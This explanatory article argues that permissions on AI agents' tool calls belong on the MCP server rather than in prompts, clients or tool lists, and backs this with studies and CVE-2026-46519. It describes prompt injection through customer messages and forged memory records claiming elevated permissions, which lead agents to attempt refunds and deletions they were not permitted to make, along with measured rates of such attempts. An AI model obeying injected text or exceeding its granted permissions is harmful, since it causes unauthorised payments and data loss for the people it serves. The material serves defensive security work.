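# Server-side authorization of AI agents' tool calls, and why checks in the client or on one path fail

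## What happens when an agent calls a tool, and where can permission be checked?

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act. It can look up an order, query a database, move money or run a shell command by calling tools, which are functions that a program makes available to the model. A tool call is a structured request, which the model usually writes, that names a tool and gives its arguments. With server-side authorization, the program that runs the tool first decides, for every call, whether the caller may take that specific action. Many systems make that decision earlier, in the model's instructions, in the app on the user's machine, or in the list of tools that the model sees. Checks in those places are easy to build and can be useful, but a caller can bypass all of them.

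The problem has grown with the number of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026, a rising share of which take actions. The count covers public code for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that agents use to find and call tools on a server. MCP's main code libraries had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the standard's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

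For example, a shop's support staff might work through an agent with three tools. `read_order` returns the details of an order. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount as arguments and sends money back to the customer. `change_payout_account` replaces the bank account that receives the shop's takings. Ana works in support and may read orders and refund up to $100. Ben is a manager and may use all three tools. A third caller can reach the shop's server over the network but has no role at the shop and may not use any of the tools.

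### One refund, from request to effect

Ana types that order 1042 arrived broken and that the customer should get $40 back. Her message goes to the harness, the program that passes messages to the model, reads the model's tool calls and has them executed.

Before the model can pick a tool, the harness has to find out which tools exist, a step MCP calls discovery. The harness (the "host" in MCP's terms) runs a separate client for each server, according to Model Context Protocol's description of the architecture. The client sends the shop's server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments. The harness gives the model this list along with Ana's message.

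The model then writes a call to `issue_refund`. At this stage the call is only text, and no money has moved. The harness reads it, perhaps shows it to Ana for confirmation, and hands it to the client, which sends the server a `tools/call` request. This is invocation. In the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), and leaving out some compulsory metadata, Ana's refund looks like this:

```json
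{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "1042", "amount": 40 }
  }
}
```

It does not mention Ana. The missing metadata would not identify her either, because it names only the client program and its version. If the server uses MCP's authorization scheme, the evidence of who is asking is an access token, sent separately in the header of the web request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send that token with every request, and the server to confirm that the token is valid and that the issuer meant it for this server.

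The server looks up the function named `issue_refund` and runs it. This function is the execution endpoint, the code that turns a tool call into a real effect. Here it tells the shop's payment provider to send $40, and it authenticates with the shop's key, not with any credential of Ana's. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP systems as generally working this way. The backend accepts or refuses a request based only on the server's identity and has no way to identify which agent triggered it. The provider moves the money. The result goes back through the server and the client to the harness, which adds it to the model's context, and the model tells Ana that the refund went through or writes another call.

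Discovery and invocation are separate requests, and invocation does not depend on discovery. Since the July 2026 revision, MCP has had no sessions. Each request carries everything the server needs to handle it, and any copy of the server can answer. So a client can send `tools/call` for a tool that was never in any list it received. The standard allows a server to tailor the list to the caller's permissions. Ana's list could leave out `change_payout_account`, but the function would still be on the server.

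### Deciding and enforcing

Authentication establishes who the caller is, while authorization decides whether that caller may take a particular action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request and authorizing as granting access. When Ana signs in, she authenticates herself, but that doesn't determine whether she may refund $150. MCP servers use different error codes for the two kinds of failure, returning 401 when the token is missing or invalid and 403 when it is valid but doesn't grant sufficient permission.

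MCP builds on OAuth, a standard for granting one program limited access to another. OAuth's "authorization server" issues tokens, and despite its name, it does not decide whether Ana's refund is allowed. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the authorization server establishes who the caller is and what they were granted, while the MCP server checks whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows this call. The server's developer writes that policy. MCP requires servers to have "proper access controls" but doesn't specify what those controls are, and the token scheme itself is optional. A developer can implement the whole scheme correctly without writing any code that enforces Ana's $100 limit.

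Enforcing the limit requires per-call authorization, which checks whether each tool call is allowed, including its argument values, just before the call runs. It has two parts. The decision point is the code or service that applies the policy. It receives Ana's identity, the tool's name, the order number and the amount, and returns allow or deny. The enforcement point is the code that can stop the call from running. Both can be a few lines in the refund function, or they can be separate products. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, Amazon's guidance for companies that build agents on AWS, uses a gateway in front of the tools as the enforcement point and a rules engine behind it as the decision point. The rules can use the caller's role, the tool's arguments and the time of day.

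A decision to deny a tool call has no effect unless something enforces it. Amazon's gateway, for example, has a log-only mode that lets developers see what the rules would allow or deny on live traffic before they turn enforcement on. This is a sensible way to test new rules, but in this mode, calls that the log records as denied still go ahead, even if the policy is correct and the decision point works.

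Sometimes the check can't reach a clear decision. The rules may not mention the third caller, the amount may arrive as a word instead of a number, or the rules engine may time out. A check that fails closed denies the call in all such cases. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for denying by default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a system grants access only where a rule permits it, a faulty rule usually locks out someone who should have access, and that person complains. A faulty rule in a system that allows everything not forbidden lets in someone who shouldn't have access, and in normal use nobody notices.

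### Who might attack, and what they can skip

Whether a check works depends on who is trying to get past it. One kind of attacker controls text that the model reads. For example, a customer can write anything in the message on order 1042, and when Ana has the agent read that order, the customer's words enter the model's context along with hers. If those words include instructions, the model may follow them, which is called prompt injection. The resulting call looks like any other because it comes through Ana's session and carries her token.

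The other kind of attacker bypasses the model and sends `tools/call` requests straight to the server from their own program. This could be the third caller, or it could be Ana, who has a valid token and might want to refund $5,000 to a friend. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, an outsider who can send requests to a server that a legitimate user has already authorized but who controls neither the server nor its credentials.

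Surapani and colleagues list other attacker positions, including a tool provider who misdescribes a tool and an insider who hands out overly broad credentials. They assume that models are unreliable rather than malicious, and that the system should treat a model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself. The shop's server should therefore expect any tool name with any arguments, whoever or whatever wrote the call. A correct check limits an injected call to what Ana may do, because the call has her permissions, and refuses every call from the third caller, who has none.

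A check could sit in six places between Ana's message and the payment.

| Place | What a check there might be | Who can alter or skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction to the model not to refund more than $100 for support staff | Anyone whose text reaches the model may get it to disregard the instruction; a direct caller never meets it |
| Tool list | Ana's list omits `change_payout_account` | Any caller who knows or guesses the tool's name |
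| Client | The app rejects amounts over $100 before sending | Whoever runs the client can change it or write another |
| Harness | The harness compares each call with Ana's role before dispatching it | Whoever runs the harness, and any caller who can reach the server without it |
| Server | The refund function waits for an "allow" before it contacts the payment provider | The server's operator, and anyone with another route to the same effect |
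| Backend | The payment provider refuses refunds over a set limit | The backend's operator; but the provider usually sees the shop's key and cannot tell Ana from Ben |

How much a check in the harness protects depends on where the harness runs. Ana can edit the harness if it runs on her laptop, but not if the shop hosts it. A check in a hosted harness protects against injected calls, as long as the server accepts requests only from that harness. If an attacker can reach the server directly, only the checks in the last two rows help. But checks lower in the table have less information about what Ana was trying to do, because they run closer to the payment provider.

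### Older rules that still apply

Web developers faced the problem of client-side checks long before AI agents existed. *CWE-602*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers any server that relies on the client for a mechanism meant to protect the server. In the entry's example, a server accepts one command to sign in and another to change a user's address. The client sends the second only if the first succeeded, but the server doesn't check that it did. Anyone who removes the sign-in step from the client can therefore change an address without signing in.

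MITRE recommends repeating on the server every security check that the client makes. The client's checks are still useful because they tell honest users early that a value isn't allowed, and because a forbidden value that reaches the server anyway may be a sign of an attack. For example, if the app doesn't let Ana enter $150 but a $150 request arrives from her account, the request is worth investigating. The server should also repeat any check the model makes, because it has to treat the model as part of the program that sent the request.

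A server-side check works only if every call goes through it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every protected object for authority. This includes access during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. At the shop, a nightly script that retries failed refunds has to pass the same check as Ana's calls. If Ana leaves the support team at noon, the server must not use an approval it stored at nine to allow her refunds that afternoon.

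Many MCP servers fall short of this. Huang and colleagues examined 6,137 of them with a program that traces each path from an incoming `tools/call` to a sensitive operation and looks for an authorization check along the way. When the code didn't show clearly whether there was a check, the program made test calls and recorded whether they succeeded. In 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, authorization was missing, cached or reused across calls. Often a user authorizes the server once, and the server reuses that authorization for whoever calls next. The figure includes both servers that never check and servers that rely on an earlier result. It also counts programs rather than live installations, so the share that an outsider could exploit may be much lower.

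Reusing an approval in this way is one form of a problem that Norm Hardy named in 1988. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

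The compiler's code for writing output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when the compiler received the extra permission. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and its user's, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its caller and is induced to use that authority on the caller's behalf. The shop's server is in the same position as the compiler. It holds a key that can refund any amount, and it acts for Ana, whose limit is $100. If it passes her arguments along under its own key without checking her limit, the payment provider processes a $5,000 refund as a normal request.

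Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let the compiler choose whose authority to act under, but this soon proved too narrow because some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. With these, a user could hand over only files that the user was allowed to write. Ordinary tool calls don't carry capabilities; an order number, for example, is a string that anyone can type. Model Context Protocol's advice on identifiers that a server hands out, such as a shopping-basket number, is that a handle is "a name, not a capability", and that servers with authenticated callers should check the caller's right to it on every call.

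Agents make the deputy easier to confuse. At Tymshare, somebody had to run the compiler and type the name of the billing file. Surapani and colleagues point out that with an agent, the hostile request can arrive inside a document, an email or a tool's response, and that the next action is picked by a model whose behaviour is probabilistic and depends on what it has just read. The customer who wrote the message on order 1042 doesn't need an account on the shop's server. They only need an employee with a valid token to ask the agent to read the message.

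## Why is an instruction in the prompt not a permission check?

An agent normally has a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the harness places before anything the user types. The easiest way for the shop's developer to set Ana's limit is to add a line there: "Support staff may refund at most $100." This probably works in ordinary use. When Ana asks for a $150 refund, the model replies that Ben has to approve it.

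That line is weak because a language model reads the system prompt, Ana's message, the customer's complaint and the results of earlier tool calls as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The host program assigns markers that separate these parts, but a customer can still write a claim of authority inside their own part. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, points out that such a claim is just more tokens under the attacker's control. If the message on order 1042 says that a manager has approved $400, the model can judge only whether that sounds plausible. Code in the refund function could instead check the shop's own records for Ben's approval.

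An instruction in the prompt also can't reliably block a tool call. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one. A rule in the prompt lowers the probability of the tokens that would make up a $400 refund call, but it doesn't rule them out, and other text in the sequence can make them likely again. Developers can set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the pick, to zero so that the software always takes the most likely token. This makes the answer to one exact input more repeatable, but it doesn't stop an attacker from trying a different input.

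One of Leong's experiments shows that text in an agent's memory, which it keeps for later use, can lead it to break a rule in its prompt. The system prompt gave the agent read-only access and barred it from deleting files, and the user asked for a deletion anyway. Leong varied only one record in the agent's memory. The agent made no delete calls in 150 trials without a record, 150 with a record that forbade the deletion, and 150 with a record that gave an operational reason for it. When the record said that the agent's permissions were temporarily elevated, 53 of 150 trials produced a delete call. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, made the call in all 50 of its trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none.

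### How often models choose a forbidden tool

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measures how much difference a written rule makes. It uses a catalogue of 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, sorted into domains such as payments, identity and analytics. In each of 200 hand-written tasks, an agent is allowed to use only one domain's tools but gets a request best suited to a tool from another. For example, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund. The model sees between 71 and 182 tools at once, both permitted and forbidden.

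Three models attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, the model had no guidance about which tools it was allowed to use. In the second, the system prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the model picked a forbidden tool, with 50 tasks for each type of attack.

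| Model and condition | Names the forbidden action | Implies it | Claims higher authority | Builds up to it in steps | All 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no guidance | 52 | 52 | 56 | 34 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no guidance | 62 | 82 | 84 | 36 | 66.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no guidance | 58 | 82 | 96 | 38 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, allowlist in prompt | 34 | 58 | 34 | 22 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, allowlist in prompt | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
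| Claude Haiku 4.5, allowlist in prompt | 12 | 12 | 22 | 0 | 11.5 |
| All three, forbidden tools removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

In the rows without guidance, the model had no list of permitted tools, so picking the best match was hardly disobedience. Those rates show how strongly the tasks encourage use of the forbidden tool, although Uppala's abstract describes them as occurring even when the model had instructions not to use the tools.

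In the allowlist rows, listing the permitted tools in the prompt cut Llama's rate from 66% to 4%, but Qwen's only from 48.5% to 37%. On implied requests, Qwen did slightly worse with the list than without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often called tools outside the list when a request claimed authority. Uppala concludes that a developer can't predict from a model's general ability whether it will keep to a list. Three models are limited evidence for that, though the gap between Qwen and the other two is far too wide to be chance. Uppala also estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request.

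A model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list, so filtering gives the 0% results in the last row by construction, whatever the model or tasks.

The design probably overstates how often these models would break the rule in practice, because Uppala used forced tool choice, which requires the model to call a tool. A second run let the models decline, and included 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of them, against 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. These requests were not the 200 adversarial tasks, so the rates can't be compared directly, but Haiku's 11.5% might well shrink if it could decline. Llama, which broke the rule least often in the table, called a tool for 87% of these requests, though not necessarily a forbidden one. All three are small or inexpensive models, and Uppala tried only one wording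 of the rule.

### Attempted calls and executed calls

Uppala's percentages measure what models request, but whether a request has any effect depends on the code that receives it. Leong ran a test that separates requests from their effects. The agent had a tool that deletes every file in a workspace, and Leong put the rule for using it in two places. The system prompt contained a signed, expiring token and explained that high-risk calls require one, but the model could ignore this. The program that runs the tools, which is outside the model, checked that each high-risk call carried a valid token and refused the call if it didn't.

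With a forged record in the context, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it in every trial, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it. Each model had at least 316 trials. No forbidden deletion went through for any of the four models.

That zero is also true by construction, because code that refuses every call without a token will refuse these. The useful result is the difference between how many unauthorised deletions the models attempted and how many went through. For the three models that kept trying, the gate allowed between 97.5% and 98.2% of authorised deletions, so it wasn't blocking everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted no unauthorised deletions, so its results can't show whether the gate would have stopped them.

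That test used no real files and covered only the models' attempts and the gate's rule. Leong later put real files behind the gate and gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a record containing a deletion request, but issued no token. The models attempted 123 deletions across 105 of 150 trials. The gate denied all of them, and snapshots of the directory before and after confirmed that no files had been deleted.

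### Do better models make the check unnecessary?

Most of the models that failed these tests are old or cheap. A company with money at stake could buy a better one, and there is good evidence that this would help.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), which mainly audits agent frameworks, also summarises a test of 27 models. Each model read injected text that presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. The test program recorded whether the model attempted the action and blocked any real effect. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagships. GPT-4o-mini attempted the action every time, while the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a flagship, had a rate of 0.000. The means are given without confidence intervals, and some flagships did badly. Mellafe Zuvic also argues that the cheaper models suit high-volume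 agents, which would make 0.603 the more relevant figure for a shop like Ana's. That argument is based on prices, since the test has no data on which models companies deploy.

Later models do better still. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic tested it on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, made up of 1,804 injection attacks that had worked against several models. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success, and 0.0% in the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to the shop's.

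OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, reports similar results. In the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of injections hidden in third-party content, and 99.99% of attempts by a user to override instructions that rank above the user's. The second test closely resembles the shop's case, where a person wants to exceed a written limit. On Gray Swan's attacks, Astra's failure rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for its predecessor. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives higher failure rates for that earlier model, although it led its field. A strong attack got through 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is hard to doubt that resistance has improved.

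The shop still needs a server-side check even though the model now breaks the instruction only once in a thousand tries. The third caller's requests never pass through the model, so a better model can't block them.

The question is closer for injected text, where the low attack success rates come from Gray Swan's benchmark, a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security, and it also tested its models against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve on its own attempts. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, the standard version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them reduced the stronger version's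 success rate to 12.80%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

Two facts about the Shade test favour the better model, Fable 5.1. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios it then attacked, which real attackers can rarely do. Anthropic also traced every successful attack to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which handles some requests that Anthropic's filters redirect and answered about 64% of requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded.

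That record is impressive for Fable 5.1, but it is also a reason not to keep a permission in its prompt, because a developer who trusted Fable 5.1 to apply the rule would have had Opus 4.8 applying it most of the time. The handover was much rarer in the benchmark's tool-use scenarios, at under 10%, but the developer doesn't control when it happens.

Behaviour can differ even under one model name. Leong tested GPT-4.1 with one type of attack and one system prompt, and grouped the answers by an identifier for the server configuration that produced them. The model made the forbidden call in 1 of 126 trials on one configuration and in 16 of 74 on another. The setting also affects whether an attack works. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without added safeguards,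 the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

Wording can matter more than either. In Leong's trials, GPT-5.5 made no delete calls when the forged record carried conspicuous markers of authority. That result did not show that it would resist other wordings. It complied in 84% of trials when the record calmly asked it to clear temporary files, and in every trial when the record presented the deletion as something others had already agreed to. Mellafe Zuvic reports the same pattern for Gemma 3 12B, which ignored every crude injection but followed 57% of those that presented the same action as part of the task.

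An attacker can automate the search for such wording. Leong used one model to rewrite attacks on another, and within 50 queries found a version that always beat the strongest prompt-based defence on GPT-4.1-mini. The same method failed against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries, so some models do resist this attack. The developer has to test a model to find out whether it does, and test again when the model changes.

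Small rates also add up over repeated attempts. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures of 33.6% and 63% are lower, probably because attempts aren't independent, as the attack succeeds quickly in some scenarios and keeps failing in others. The formula therefore overstates the risk, but the risk still rises with more attempts. An attacker can also try many targets at once. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them. If customers' messages tried to trick the shop's agent 10,000 times and succeeded once in a thousand, the shop would pay out ten refunds it didn't owe, and the attacker would choose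 the amounts if the limit were only in the prompt.

Code can fail too. Leong's monitor at first accepted signed records dated ten minutes in the future, because their age was negative and so passed the test for being recent. Leong found the flaw and added a rule to reject such records. A developer can find the faulty line in code, change it, and confirm that the same input is now rejected every time, but a model that follows one hostile message in a thousand has no such line to change.

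### What written instructions are good for

The line about $100 still belongs in the system prompt. Leong found that models made forbidden calls much less often when the system prompt prohibited the action. Under a prompt that allowed only reading and explicitly banned deletion, 15 models faced 50 newly written forgeries and made the forbidden call in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. GPT-4.1-mini made 120 of the 132 forbidden calls. Because the forgeries were also new, the low rate can't be attributed to the ban alone.

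In another of Leong's tests, an instruction to analyse the suspicious record before acting reduced GPT-5.5's deletions from 150 in 150 trials to none. GPT-4.1-mini made 150 deletions in 150 trials with or without the instruction. Instructions like this are easy to add, and a developer can test them on whichever model the agent uses.

They also prevent ordinary mistakes, which are likely to be far more common than attacks. OpenAI gives its agents a written confirmation policy on when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. It tested the policy on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files or accounts. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate of leaking data hardly changed. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so everyday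 rates should be lower, but even with the policy, the better model still made some payments that nobody had approved.

At the shop, a model with Ana's limit in its prompt can tell her immediately that Ben must approve the $150 refund, instead of sending a call that the server will refuse. Instructions can also cover decisions that a permission check leaves open. In Leong's sandbox, when the agent's program held a valid token for one folder, planted text still induced deletions inside that folder in 31 of 42 trials, and the gate's rules allowed them. Ana's permission to refund up to $100 also covers a $40 refund that the customer doesn't deserve. The shop can write in the prompt that a refund for damage needs a photograph, and if the model doesn't follow this instruction, the server's limit still caps the amount of each refund.

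## What goes wrong when the check sits in the client or in the list of tools?

Filtering the list of tools hides a tool from the model but doesn't by itself stop a caller from invoking it. Code builds the list, and the model can't disregard it as it could a line in the prompt. In Uppala's tests, no model picked a tool that the list left out. But the server uses the list only to answer discovery requests, and a caller can invoke a tool without making one. A hidden tool is blocked only if the server code that handles invocation rejects the call.

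### Three settings that hid tools but didn't block them

Kubernetes runs applications across a cluster of machines, and agents can manage these clusters through mcp-server-kubernetes, an open-source MCP server. *CVE-2026-46519* (Pignati, 2026) reports that the server had more than 20,000 downloads a week. Operators could restrict it to read-only tools with `ALLOW_ONLY_READONLY_TOOLS`, to non-destructive tools with `ALLOW_ONLY_NON_DESTRUCTIVE_TOOLS`, or to a list of named tools with `ALLOWED_TOOLS`. The documentation presented all three settings as access controls, and operators who served several users or roles relied on them to limit what each user or role could do.

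Before version 3.6.0, the settings changed only the answer to `tools/list`. The project's advisory, which CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, republished as *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026), traces the flaw to two functions in one file. The function that handled `tools/list` applied the operator's restriction, but the one that handled `tools/call` looked up the requested name and ran the tool without checking the restriction. In all three restricted modes, the delete tool was missing from the list but still worked for any client that called it by name, and tool names are public because the project is open source.

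The fix applies the same filter at the start of the call handler and returns an error for any tool outside the permitted set. In simplified Python (the real server is written in TypeScript), the repaired code looks like this:

```python
def list_tools():
    return [tool for tool in TOOLS.values() if allowed(tool.name)]

def call_tool(name, arguments):
    if not allowed(name):        # the check that was missing
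        raise Forbidden(name)
    return TOOLS[name].run(arguments)
```

An ordinary test would probably have missed the flaw. Suppose an operator turns on read-only mode, connects a normal client and asks the agent to delete a test application. The client fetches the tool list, which correctly omits the delete tool, so the model replies that it has no suitable tool. The application is still there, and the operator concludes that read-only mode works. But the test exercised only the discovery code, which had no bug. Finding the flaw required sending a call that a normal client would never send, as Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security did.

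OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The attack works over the network, is easy to carry out, needs only low privileges and no action by a user, and can seriously harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact as total but the attack as not automatable.

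The damage depends on what the server's own account is allowed to do in the cluster. Development and staging environments often give that account full administrator rights, in which case any client that could reach the server could take over the cluster. The server offered a login token, but the token controlled only who could connect. A logged-in client could still delete cluster resources, even if the server was restricted to a single read-only tool. GitHub classified the flaw as "incorrect authorization" in the US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-46519 Detail* (2026). The category fits because the server had a suitable rule but applied it at the wrong step.

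The repaired check is still coarse. It depends on the server process's settings, so everyone who uses one running copy gets the same tools. A shop that wants Ana and Ben to have different tools would need two copies, or a check that identifies the caller. The repaired check also tests only the tool's name. *CSIC Cyber Advisory Critical Argument Injection Vulnerability Contained Within MCP Server Kubernetes*, from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), describes a separate flaw in the same server, rated 9.8 for severity, in which the danger came from a call's arguments.

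### Annotations are information for the client

MCP also lets a server describe how risky each tool is, using four yes-or-no annotations in the tool's list entry. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, `destructiveHint` one that may destroy something, `idempotentHint` one that is safe to call again with the same arguments, and `openWorldHint` one that deals with outside parties. If the developer leaves them out, the defaults describe the riskiest case: the tool makes changes, may destroy something, isn't safe to repeat and deals with outside parties.

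If the shop's developer marks `read_order` as read-only and `issue_refund` as destructive, these annotations won't stop somebody with read-only rights from issuing refunds. The server sends annotations to the client to describe its tools. The client may act on them or ignore them, and a caller using their own program need never fetch them. If the server's call handler doesn't check the caller's rights, the refund goes through regardless of the annotation.

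The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat tool annotations as "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, the reference for the standard's TypeScript library, adds that every annotation is a hint and is not guaranteed to describe the tool faithfully. Both warnings are meant to protect a client from a dishonest server, which could mark a tool read-only and have it delete files. The shop, however, needs to protect its server from callers, which even an honest annotation cannot do.

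The standard's maintainers argued about this before they adopted annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. They settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much to rely on it. In a later post, Model Context Protocol (2026) states that annotations "aren't enforcement". The post recommends that if a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, the guarantee should go in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime instead.

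Annotations from an honest server are still useful to an honest client. Visual Studio Code's Copilot runs tools marked read-only without asking the user and shows a confirmation dialog for all others, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), while ChatGPT's developer mode labels each tool "READ" or "WRITE". GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that lists only the tools annotated as read-only, and about 17% of its users turn it on. A server can also enforce its own annotations by refusing every call to a tool that its developer hasn't marked read-only. The server's call handler then provides the protection, using the annotations only to look up which calls to refuse.

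### What an approval dialog can and can't protect

Clients most often use annotations to decide when to ask the user for approval. The Model Context Protocol recommends but doesn't require that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients show the arguments before sending them so the user can notice data going somewhere it shouldn't. It does require access control on the server.

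A dialog can stop some calls that a server-side check would let through. Say Ana asks the agent to read order 1042, and the customer's message on that order leads the model to write a $95 refund. Ana may refund up to $100, so the server-side check, which doesn't see what she asked the agent to do, allows the refund. A dialog that shows her "refund, order 1042, $95" lets her object that she only asked to read the order. It also lets her catch ordinary mistakes, such as the right refund on the wrong order.

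All of this works only if Ana's client shows the dialog and she wants to prevent the call. If she is the one trying to send $5,000 to a friend, she'll click "approve". The third caller, who writes their own client, never sees a dialog. The server can't distinguish a call Ana approved from one a script sent with her token, because an ordinary `tools/call` request has no field that proves a person approved it.

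According to Model Context Protocol's announcement, MCP's July 2026 revision lets the server request input from the user, such as a confirmation, in the middle of a tool call. The server answers the call with the request, the client asks the user, and then the client sends the call again with the answer attached. This is better than hoping that every client will ask at the right moment. But the client still writes the answer, so a caller's own program can fill in "accept" without showing the question to anybody. If the shop needs Ben's consent to a large refund, the server has to get it directly from Ben, through a login it can verify.

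The user can judge only what the dialog shows, and part of that comes from the server that provides the tool. Schneider's analysis of MCP security describes a server that gives a harmless tool description for the user to approve and later substitutes a different one. It cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients didn't ask again when a description changed, though clients may have improved since. Skipping the dialog for read-only tools is also risky, even if they are labeled correctly. `read_order` changes nothing at the shop, but it is the tool that brings the customer's text into the model's context.

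Some agents run with nobody watching. According to the Model Context Protocol post on annotations, developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing. A nightly job that processes returns has no user to ask, so unless it stops and waits for one, its only protection is the server's checks.

### One person's authorization, used by every caller

The Kubernetes server had a rule and skipped it during invocation. Huang and colleagues looked for a wider fault, which they call caller identity confusion. It occurs when a server accepts a tool call on the strength of an authorization that somebody else obtained. They found three patterns among MCP servers:

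- **No authorization.** The server runs every call that arrives.
- **Authorization once per server.** A user signs in or supplies a credential, the server stores the result, and later calls use it whoever sends them.
- **Authorization per caller.** The server ties the authorization to the caller who obtained it and requires a new one when somebody else calls.

If the shop used the middle pattern, the server would store Ben's authorization in memory when he signed in at nine. If the third caller sent a request at ten to change the payout account, the server would find Ben's valid authorization in memory and run the tool, without the third caller having to steal a password or token.

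Huang and colleagues' analyser, MCPAuthChecker, follows each tool call through the program, because the server does contain authorization code and searching for the word "authorize" wouldn't find this fault. It first locates the points where an incoming `tools/call` request causes code to run. These can be hard to find because developers attach functions to tool names in many ways, and some servers assemble the set of tools only when they start. The analyser recognises seven styles of tool registration and uses CodeQL, a system for searching code by its structure, to extract each tool's name, function and location in the source.

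From each of those functions, the analyser traces calls until it reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a system command, opening a file, sending a network request or controlling a device. The analysis is path-sensitive, meaning that it looks for authorization on that particular path. A check on the path to the refund function doesn't count for the payout function. The analyser also records the kind of authorization, whether the check happens at startup or on each call, and whether it depends on the caller. It counts a path as unprotected if the path relies only on an authorization that the server stored earlier.

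Reading code doesn't always show what a stored authorization permits, because that depends on what happened earlier while the program was running. When the effect of a tool's authorization logic is unclear from its code, the analyser starts the server and makes test calls through a proxy. If a call reaches the sensitive operation without an authorization failure or a prompt, the tool is open under the existing authorization. Huang and colleagues ran these tests on their own machines and didn't touch live services.

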